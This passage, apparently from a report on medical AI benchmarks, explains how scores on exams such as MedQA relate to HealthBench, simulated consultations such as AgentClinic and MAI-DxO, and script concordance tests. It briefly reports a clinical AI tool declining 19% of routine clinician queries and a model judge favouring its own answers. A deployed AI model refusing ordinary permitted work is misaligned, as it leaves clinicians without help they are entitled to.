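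The most likely explanation is a shared general ability. Larger and newer models tended to be better at arithmetic, programming and medicine alike, so almost any good test could rank them. MedQA scores correlated slightly more strongly with the general benchmarks (0.87 on average) than with the other medical ones (0.81). However, clinical performance correlated less strongly with some tests, at only 0.42 for MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and 0.30 for a set of anatomy questions.

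A hospital that chose GPT-4 over a small open model in 2024 because of its MedQA score would probably have chosen well, but it could have made the same choice from the models' arithmetic scores, so MedQA's medical content added little to the prediction of which model would do better on clinical tasks.

### Why the link weakens among the best models

The correlation between MedQA scores and clinical performance depends on which models are compared. Across weak and strong models, differences in MedQA score are large and usually reflect large differences in ability. Among models that all score near 95%, the score differences are tiny, while everything else that affects clinical performance varies as much as before. The correlation therefore tends to be weaker among these models, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

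The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Measure both scores in standard deviations across a broad group of models, and let r be the correlation between them. MedQA then accounts for a share r² of the variation in clinical scores, and other things account for the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only models with similar MedQA scores, so that the spread of those scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. MedQA now contributes only r²u², but the other part is still 1 − r². The new correlation is

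r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the broad group is spread evenly between 55% and 95% on MedQA, and a hospital considers only models between 85% and 95%. The spread has shrunk to a quarter, so with r = 0.59,

r′ = (0.59 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.348 + 0.022) ≈ 0.18

A moderate correlation has become a very weak one, although nothing about MedQA or the models has changed.

The formula assumes that clinical performance rises in a straight line with MedQA score, that models scatter equally widely around that line at every score, and that only MedQA score determines which models are kept. It applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, not to rank correlations. Kim and Yoon report a Pearson correlation of 0.63 for MedQA, which would fall to 0.20 under the formula.

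The assumption of a straight line is the most doubtful. Going from 94% to 97% halves a model's errors, which may matter more in practice than going from 60% to 63%. If so, the correlation would fall less. But on a saturated test, differences between models also come from luck and mistakes in the answer key, which would make the correlation fall further. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, scored 100% on MedQA with its Darwin model in September 2026, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). To get that score, the model presumably had to match the answer key's mistakes too.

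Range restriction is visible in a study by Warner and colleagues, who ranked models on 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, including MedQA, and ranked 12 of the models again on open-ended tasks. Eight of those 12 were among the leaders on the checkable benchmarks. Within this group, the two rankings have a correlation of about −0.14, so doing better on one set of tasks did not predict doing better on the other. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on checkable tasks but eighth of 12 on open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 came fifth on checkable tasks and first on open-ended ones. Adding the four weaker models raises the correlation to between 0.47 and 0.58, depending on their order on the checkable benchmarks.

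Eight models is a very small sample, and the judges may have affected the result. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, helped mark most of the open-ended answers, and OpenAI's models did well on them. Still, including four weaker models was enough to change the correlation from none to moderate.

Across a wide range of models, multiple-choice scores can be a good guide to how the models rank on open-ended questions about the same subject matter. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 23 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on the same questions about hospital discharge summaries with and without answer options. Scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.95, although every model scored lower without options on questions about the content of the notes.

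### How HealthBench marks an open-ended answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 as a test closer to how people use chatbots. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and a member of the public or a health professional, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026) for a study in *Nature Medicine*. The model being tested writes the next reply instead of choosing from a list of options. Doctors have written a marking rubric for each conversation.

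According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion in a rubric describes one thing a reply might do and carries positive points if that would be good or negative points if it would be bad. The grader decides only whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose the man with painful urination tells a chatbot that he always uses condoms and asks whether he just needs to drink more water. An invented rubric might look like this:

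| Criterion | Points | Met by the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a test for sexually transmitted infections | +8 | Yes |
| Asks about other recent sexual partners | +6 | No |
| Explains which symptoms need urgent care | +4 | Yes |
| Suggests taking leftover antibiotics without a test | −6 | Yes |

The reply earns 8 + 4 − 6 = 6 points out of a possible 18, or 33%. On MedQA, the same model might have picked chlamydia and got full marks. Unlike MedQA, the rubric also gives credit for asking a question and deducts points for dangerous advice. But the rubric-based test stops after one reply, so a model that asks about other partners never has to respond to the answer.

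There are far too many replies for doctors to mark, so a model grades them. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the standard grader is GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, and that OpenAI checked its marking against doctors' judgements. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' conversations with a model, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

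A rubric total can also hide serious omissions. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five deliberately hard cases they had written, with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80–90% of the least important criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones. All three missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. Five hard cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

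### General models against tools built for doctors

In a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for doctors. They tested the systems on 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's own GPT system during routine care. Twelve doctors rated the answers to the clinicians' queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors rated each answer.

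The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the doctors' ratings come from the *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' mean rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
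| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led on all three tests, and all 12 doctors ranked them above the clinical tools. MedQA put the five systems in the same order as the doctors' average ratings, but the sizes of the gaps didn't match. Gemini answered 36 more MedQA questions correctly than Claude, yet the doctors' ratings showed no significant difference between them. Claude answered only three more than OpenEvidence, which would group Claude with the clinical tools on MedQA score alone, but the doctors rated Claude's answers clearly higher.

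Choosing a single best model is harder still, because Gemini came first on MedQA by 3.2 points, GPT-5.2 came first on HealthBench by 8.7, and the doctors' ratings didn't separate the two. The leader also changed as new models came out. An earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 led on both MedQA (96.2%) and HealthBench (97.0%), though its MedQA lead over Gemini was small enough to be chance. General models were ahead of the clinical tools in both versions, so the ranking of the two groups was more stable than the order of the top models.

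Each of the three tests has weaknesses. The general models could search the web throughout, so they may have found some MedQA questions there. OpenAI made HealthBench, and an OpenAI model came first on it. After a reviewer objected to GPT-4.1 as the only HealthBench grader, the researchers replaced it with a panel of the same three general models they were testing. They now call HealthBench supplementary and treat the doctors' ratings as their main evidence.

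Those ratings don't depend on a public benchmark or an AI judge, but the doctors often disagreed about individual answers, usually by one point. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity (2.84), and UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, so some of the gap comes from presentation and caution rather than medical knowledge.

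*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both companies criticized the study. UpToDate said the study had a small sample and that others couldn't reproduce it. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed the relevant interests.

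A second study soon reached the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. Doctors judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's 45% of the time and less accurate 15% of the time, and the rest were ties. OpenEvidence also won, by smaller margins, on 187 questions from HealthBench, the benchmark on which it had trailed badly in the other study.

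According to Spichak, the company helped collect the data and paid the doctors, which is a reason for caution. But the result held among doctors who had no OpenEvidence account. The two studies may also disagree because they used different versions of some systems, or because one had the better of two answers chosen while the other marked each answer against a rubric.

AI judges could also account for part of the difference on HealthBench. When Feng and colleagues had three language models compare the same pairs of answers, the models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best but ranked the others quite differently. GPT-5.5 was especially likely to prefer its own answers. HealthBench's graders may do better because they have a rubric, which these judges lacked.

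The source of the questions probably also matters. The NYU queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general model, and the other set came from doctors who had chosen OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool is good at and bring it those questions, so each study may have favoured the kind of system its users already liked. A hospital choosing between systems this close in performance would do better to have its doctors compare answers to their own questions, including ones they wouldn't normally put to either tool.

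## What happens when an agent must question the patient and order tests?

In both the NYU and OpenEvidence comparisons, a doctor wrote the query and chose which facts to include. An agent that sees patients on its own starts with little more than a complaint and has to find out the rest. Researchers test this by turning exam questions into consultations with a simulated patient, a program that plays a patient from a hidden case file. Models from 2023 and 2024 were much less accurate in these consultations than on the exam questions. Newer agents do far better, and on very hard published cases they beat general physicians in the same simulation.

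### How AgentClinic turns a question into a consultation

Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) built *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic that several later studies have reused. They started with 215 MedQA cases that call for a diagnosis. GPT-4 sorted the facts of each case into a structured file, which the researchers checked by hand. They then divided each file among four agents, each of which sees only its own part.

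The doctor agent is the model under test and receives only a short statement of its task. *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents* (2024) explains that the patient agent has the symptoms, medical history and habits but not the diagnosis, so it can't reveal the answer. The measurement agent holds the examination findings and test results and releases each one when the doctor agent requests that examination or test. The moderator agent holds the correct diagnosis.

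The doctor agent has 20 turns, and each question to the patient or request for a measurement uses one. It must then name a diagnosis without seeing any options, and the moderator marks it right or wrong. The agent gets no credit for having the right disease second on its list, and it loses no credit for ordering useless tests.

### The man with painful urination, as a consultation

If we rebuilt the painful urination case in the AgentClinic format, we might tell the doctor agent only that a 27-year-old man has come to urgent care because it hurts to urinate. The agent would have to gather the rest of the information itself.

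| What the exam item supplies | What the doctor agent must do | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of pain, no blood, no earlier episodes | Ask when it began, what the urine looks like and whether it has happened before | Patient agent |
| Condoms with his girlfriend | Ask about sex and protection | Patient agent |
| Unprotected sex in Cancun | Ask about other partners or recent travel | Patient agent |
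| No sores, rash or kidney tenderness | Request an examination of the skin, genitals and back | Measurement agent |
| White cells and a positive esterase test | Order a urine test | Measurement agent |
| No growth in the culture | Order a urine culture | Measurement agent |
| Four possible causes | Think of the possible causes | Nobody |

An agent that asked about one thing at a time could easily need a dozen turns. It could also stop too early if it accepted the remark about condoms and ordered only the urine test, because the white cells would seem to confirm an ordinary bladder infection. In the exam, the same model would probably still have picked chlamydia, because an ordinary bladder infection isn't one of the four options.

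The consultation format also makes answers harder to mark. In the exam item, chlamydia only had to be a better answer than three other options. Without the list, gonorrhoea is a reasonable suspicion too. The item contains no result for a specific test for either infection, so the designers of a simulation have to decide what the measurement agent should return. Some answers that a moderator marks wrong may therefore be sensible readings of an incomplete case.

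### AgentClinic's results

When GPT-4 played the patient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the cases correctly, GPT-4 51.6%, Mixtral 8x7B 37.1%, GPT-3.5 36.6%, GPT-4o 34.2%, Llama 3 70B 19.0% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. Other teams have published ordinary exam scores for three of these models. The Medprompt researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on MedQA. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 2,000 four-option questions, 1,800 of them from MedQA.

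| Model | Exam questions with options | AgentClinic consultation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4 | 78.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 36.6% |

The prompts and model versions differ between the columns, so the size of each drop is approximate. GPT-4o scored highest of the three on the exam but lowest in the consultation. Across all seven models, Schmidgall and colleagues found that MedQA accuracy only weakly predicted accuracy in the simulated clinic.

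Seven models are too few to measure that link well, and the consultation scores are less certain than the published margins suggest. GPT-4's margin is 3.3 points either way, which is about one standard error for 215 cases, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. GPT-4 led GPT-4o by 17 points on those cases, but by only five (40.2% against 35.5%) in the English part of a separate seven-language test, which used about half as many cases. Across all seven languages, GPT-4 averaged only 20.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 48.4%.

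GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 25% when the researchers cut its turns from 20 to 10, probably because it had to guess before it had the facts. It also did slightly worse with 30 turns than with 20, perhaps because the longer conversation was harder to use. The model playing the patient had a smaller effect. GPT-4 scored 52% when GPT-4 played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did, so the score partly depends on how informative the simulated patient is.

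A low score didn't always mean that the model lacked medical knowledge. Llama 3 70B's score rose from about 21% to 41% when it could keep a notebook from one patient to the next. The notes can't have contained the next patient's diagnosis, so they may have helped mainly by improving how the model ran a consultation. GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool the researchers gave it, including the notebook.

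### Biased doctors and patients

AgentClinic can also give the doctor or patient agent a bias by adding an instruction to its prompt. For example, a patient agent can be prompted to distrust the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation, and a doctor agent can be prompted to fixate on a diagnosis it made recently.

GPT-4's accuracy fell by at most four points, from 52% to 48%, a difference of about nine cases. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor agent had a cognitive bias. In conversations that went wrong, Mixtral sometimes ignored symptoms that came up late or was reluctant to order necessary tests for patients of a particular race.

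GPT-4's small drop is weak evidence that it resists bias, because it often didn't act out the bias as instructed. In the gender bias test, it openly refused in 25 of 215 conversations. The simulated patients' opinions changed more than the diagnoses did. When a patient agent was convinced of its self-diagnosis, its confidence in the doctor fell by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale. A real patient who felt that way might not take the treatment, even if the diagnosis was right, but a model's rating of its simulated trust is poor evidence of what people would do.

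### Missing facts or missing options?

AgentClinic gives a model neither the finished case description nor the list of answers that MedQA provides. Johri and colleagues varied these two features separately in a test called CRAFT-MD. A patient agent answered the model's questions in everyday language, and a grader agent judged free-text diagnoses. The researchers presented each case in four ways, with and without four answer options.

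| What the model receives | GPT-4, with options | GPT-4, no options | GPT-3.5, with options | GPT-3.5, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% | 65.7% | 37.5% |
| Conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| Summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% | 43.5% | 12.3% |

GPT-4 fell by 55.6 points in all, from 82.0% with the vignette and options to 26.4% with neither. We can divide the fall in two ways, depending on which aid we remove first:

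options first: 33.4 points for the options, then 22.2 for the vignette

vignette first: 19.3 points for the vignette, then 36.3 for the options

Either way, removing the answer options accounts for about three-fifths of the loss, and adding the consultation accounts for about two-fifths. AgentClinic makes both changes at once, so its low scores don't reflect poor history-taking alone.

Some of the benefit of options is plain luck. If GPT-4 knew the answer to 48.6% of the vignettes and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, it would score

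0.486 + 0.514 × 0.25 ≈ 0.61

GPT-4 actually scored 82%, so the options also let it eliminate wrong answers or recognise a diagnosis it hadn't thought of. The options also made up for missing facts. When a conversation replaced the vignette, GPT-4 kept 76% of its accuracy with the options but only 54% without them. A doctor who forgets to ask about travel can still get a multiple-choice question right if only one answer fits the rest of the story.

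The summaries help explain the loss caused by the conversation itself. They contain only what the patient agent revealed, rewritten as a single paragraph like an exam vignette. If the model had gathered the facts but struggled to combine them, a summary should have helped a lot. It raised GPT-4's score by 4.2 points with answer options and by only 0.8 without them. Most of the loss therefore came from facts that never appeared in the conversation.

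That isn't always the model's fault. The researchers prompted it to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but exam vignettes often depend on laboratory results and examination findings that a patient speaking everyday language may be unable to supply. The researchers called the model's follow-up questions relevant, but questioning helped less than they had expected. When given answer options, GPT-4 scored 10.7 points higher after asking questions than it did from the opening description alone. Mistral 7B scored slightly lower after asking questions.

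A search for memorised text found no sign of the cases in GPT-4's training data, though Johri and colleagues say they don't know how much memorised text this method misses. Contamination would inflate the vignette scores and exaggerate the fall from vignettes to conversations, because a model is more likely to recognise a familiar paragraph than a new conversation about the same patient.

AgentClinic makes a similar comparison for medical images. In 120 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.2% when it received the image at the start and 35.4% when it had to request it. The other three models also lost about two points each. The models usually requested the image when they needed it, so their low scores must have been due mainly to other causes.

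### Consultations that don't end with a diagnosis

AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD score a consultation by whether the diagnosis is right. Yao and colleagues covered more of a doctor's work in MedQA-CS, which follows the discontinued Step 2 CS exam. In one part, the model acts as the medical student and works through the whole visit. In the other, it acts as the examiner and grades a student's work against expert criteria.

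MedQA-CS was harder for models than MedQA. This comparison is looser than CRAFT-MD's because the two tests use different cases and mark different things, so it can't show how much accuracy a model loses when it has to question the patient. MedQA-CS also scores the conversation at the end of the visit. An agent that diagnosed chlamydia correctly but failed to explain why the man's girlfriend may need treatment would lose no marks on AgentClinic or CRAFT-MD.

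Google built its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) specifically for such conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors in an OSCE. Trained actors played the patients in 159 scenarios and held typed conversations with both AMIE and a doctor, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including empathy.

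This is much better evidence than a conversation between two language models, because people played the patients and the comparison was blind. It also shows that a model can take a history well if its developers train it to. But the doctors were at a disadvantage, because few of them normally consult by typed chat, and they couldn't examine anyone or use their voice or manner to reassure the patient. AMIE writes long, considerate replies in seconds, which an online patient may value but a busy doctor can't easily match.

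### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis test

The strongest results on ordering tests come from Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) converted 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step consultations. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each original report is several pages long, but the agent starts with only two or three sentences. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

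A language model called the gatekeeper has the complete report and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it. The agent must name a specific test rather than request "blood work." The gatekeeper doesn't interpret results or offer hints. In pilot studies, doctors and models often ordered tests that the report didn't mention, and the gatekeeper replied that the result wasn't available, which revealed that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and questioned eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

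Another model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A four or five counts as correct, meaning that the treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians also marked 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, four of which the model had marked too strictly.

### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's scaffold, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between these diagnoses. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. The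 panel then debates and asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives its diagnosis.

Each visit also costs $300, which covers any number of questions and physical examinations until the agent orders a test. The price of a test is what one large American health system charged for it in 2023, which a program looks up by matching the test to a standard billing code. Suppose an agent questioned the man with painful urination, ordered a urine test, asked him about other partners and then ordered a chlamydia test. It would pay $600 for two visits, plus the price of the two tests.

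These prices discourage an agent from ordering everything. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, given a plain prompt, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel considered toxic substances in the hospital from the first round and asked him about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it. The total cost was $795.

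| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. The models tended to do better on the recent cases than on the full set, so this difference doesn't favor them. Most of those 56 cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

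With o3, the scaffold mainly cut costs. A single panel without a budget was only 3.3 points more accurate than the plain prompt, a difference that could be due to chance, but it spent 40% less. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across developers was 11 points. Similarly, on MedQA, a better model made most of the scaffold's contribution to accuracy unnecessary.

### Were the physicians given a fair chance?

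The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same gatekeeper and had no time limit, but couldn't use search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues imposed this rule because a search might have turned up the published case. The physicians averaged 12 minutes, about seven questions and seven tests per case. The best physician got 41% of the cases right.

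An accuracy of 20% is weak evidence of how well these doctors treat their own patients. A family doctor with a puzzling cancer case would look things up and send the patient to a specialist, who would order the decisive tests. The models, by contrast, had been trained on a vast medical literature covering every specialty. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital team.

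The version published in *Science* in October 2026 relaxed the most artificial rule by letting physicians use textbooks and web searches, though specialists still took no part. MAI-DxO reached 83% on the NEJM cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had these references, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Physicians without them got 22%, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The references therefore helped the doctors considerably but closed less than a quarter of their gap with MAI-DxO.

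Microsoft also added cases from ordinary American emergency departments, which answer the objection that a system might be good only at medical puzzles. On these cases, Microsoft AI reports 80% accuracy for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians. General physicians should know most of the conditions involved, so their low score suggests that the format reduced their accuracy. They had to request each finding by name through a chat window and match a diagnosis on file. But the models worked under the same conditions, and a 33-point gap is hard to attribute to unfamiliar software alone.

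The newer study again attributes much of the gain to better underlying models, with the scaffold adding to it, according to the Chinese technology news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026). Microsoft tried models from several developers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

### Do the low scores of 2024 still apply?

The percentages in AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD describe models that are at least two years old, and they shouldn't be used to estimate how well the agents of late 2026 take a history. In Microsoft's test, o3 beat GPT-4o by 29 points with the same plain prompt. It also spent nearly three times as much, and Nori and colleagues think the higher spending and the higher score are connected. Stronger models considered more diseases and ordered the tests needed to tell them apart, while weaker models saved money by never ordering the test that would have settled the diagnosis.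 Earlier models were thus weak at deciding what to find out, and general progress has reduced that weakness without special training in bedside skills.

AgentClinic's design probably lowered its scores too. GPT-4o scored 49.3% on Microsoft's cases but only 34.2% on AgentClinic's exam cases, which doctors would find far easier. Microsoft's test let an agent put several requests in one message and continue until it was ready to answer, while AgentClinic limited it to 20 turns with a talkative patient. The comparison is rough because the studies used different judges and possibly different versions of GPT-4o, but it is a reason not to treat either figure as the model's general ability to diagnose.

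Researchers still use AgentClinic to test newer models. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes running Google's open medical model on the 215 exam cases and on 200 more that Schmidgall's team built from hospital records. Warner and colleagues included AgentClinic in their 2026 suite, still with a default limit of 20 turns. This reuse makes it easier to compare generations of models, as long as each team also uses the same patient model. Changing the patient model alone moved GPT-4's score by up to six points.

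### What simulated patients leave out

Three clinicians rated 20 of AgentClinic's conversations for realism on a ten-point scale. They gave the patient agent an average of 6.7, the measurement agent 6.3 and the doctor agent 6.2. The patient agent talked too much and tended to repeat the doctor's question before answering. The measurement agent sometimes left out part of a result, such as most of the values in a blood count. These faults can make a simulated consultation harder than a real one.

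Other simplifications make the task easier. A patient agent built from a vignette has only the facts the exam writer included, so almost everything it mentions is relevant. It doesn't forget when the pain started or confuse two medicines. The man with painful urination might deny having other partners if his girlfriend were in the room. A patient agent could give the same denial if prompted to, but a text conversation would hide any hesitation.

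Microsoft's gatekeeper answers questions in clinical language, much like a perfectly organised medical record, and isn't meant to behave like a patient. MAI-DxO's 83% is therefore evidence that the system can choose the right questions and tests, but not that it could get the same answers from a frightened or confused person. AMIE's trained actors were closer to real patients, though they too worked from a script.

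In these simulations, test results also arrive in the next message, whereas a real patient may get worse while the doctor waits for them. Microsoft's cost estimates don't include the pain or risk of a biopsy. Every patient in the NEJM set has something seriously wrong, so the original study couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Many people who see a doctor have symptoms that will go away without treatment, and an agent that investigated all of them as thoroughly as an NEJM case would do harm.

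*ClinEnv* (2026), one of the newer, longer simulations, uses health records to build cases with several stages, so an agent has to make a series of clinical decisions instead of working towards one diagnosis. But it is still a simulation, and only studies with real users can show whether people will tell an agent what it needs to know.

Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes the study as planned, while 박 reports that it has begun. The emergency cases in the *Science* paper came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public set of records from the same hospital, so the study should show fairly directly how much of the accuracy seen in simulations remains when real patients answer the questions.

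## How do models with high exam scores handle uncertainty and real patient records?

An agent that asks the right question or orders the right test still has to decide how much the answer matters. In a hospital, it may also have to find that answer in a record that nurses, residents and specialists wrote for one another. MedQA tests neither skill, because its writers have picked out the facts and each question has one official answer. Models have done worse than experienced doctors at judging how much a new finding matters. Their results with real records are mixed. In the most favourable study, a 2024 model given emergency notes named the right diagnosis more often than two attending physicians (fully trained doctors who supervise residents).

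### How a script concordance test works

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to test judgement in cases where experts may disagree. Each question gives a short case and a hypothesis, such as a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds one new finding. The candidate rates how far the finding strengthens or weakens the hypothesis, typically on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no difference) to +2 (much more likely).

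Suppose a doctor has just met the man with painful urination and is considering chlamydia. One question might add that the patient had unprotected sex in Cancun, which makes chlamydia more likely. Another might add that his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, which does not change that likelihood.

The scale is a rough version of a calculation:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

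The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a doctor estimates a 20% chance that a patient has chlamydia, which is odds of 0.25, and the ratio for unprotected sex with a new partner is 4. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1, or a 50% chance. An irrelevant finding has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

Doctors seldom know the exact ratio for the patient in front of them, so the test has no official answers. Instead, a panel of experienced doctors takes it first, and candidates score points for agreeing with them. The usual rule is

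credit for an answer = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular answer

An invented panel of 15 doctors might respond to the Cancun question like this:

| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 9 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

Because the panel members disagree with one another, a doctor whose answers were distributed exactly like theirs would average only 0.79 on this question. Good doctors therefore score well below 100%. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports that, among 155 people who took such a test, specialists averaged 76.7%, residents 71.2% and medical students 51.6%.

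### Ten models against students and doctors

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten sets covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the sets had never been public, so models are less likely to have seen them than MedQA. At least one set had been taken by each of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The team's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, and the final paper, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, covered ten.

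OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the final paper. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several sets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

Specialists also lose marks on this kind of test, so the gap between 67.8% and a MedQA score in the nineties doesn't mean the models lost a third of their ability. Comparing the models with doctors is more informative. The best models of early 2025 scored somewhere between students and experienced clinicians on this test, while models of the same generation outscored nearly all human candidates on written exams.

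The models also ranked differently. On MedQA, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about eight points, but here it was nearly six points behind. The reasoning model o3 came first, while some other reasoning models did poorly. PcMED Project takes those poor results as a sign that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible when the evidence is uncertain. Given o3's result, that may be true of only some models.

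The models' most common fault was overconfidence. They chose the ends of the scale too often, and the reasoning models did this most. They also had trouble leaving a hypothesis unchanged when new details were irrelevant. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. According to ICT&health's *Study* (2025), they tried to justify such details instead of dismissing them.

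If most of a panel chose +1 and a model answers +2, it loses marks even though it has interpreted the finding correctly and may only be using the scale more emphatically than doctors do. Answering +1 when the panel chose 0 is a more serious fault, because the model has treated an irrelevant finding as evidence. With the man who has painful urination, it might treat his mother's arthritis as a sign of lupus and order blood tests that he doesn't need.

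A model could easily have this weakness and still score well on MedQA. The vignettes contain few irrelevant facts, and a model that overweights one will still answer correctly if the right option fits better than the other three. Exam practice may even encourage the habit, because an odd detail in a vignette is usually relevant to the answer.

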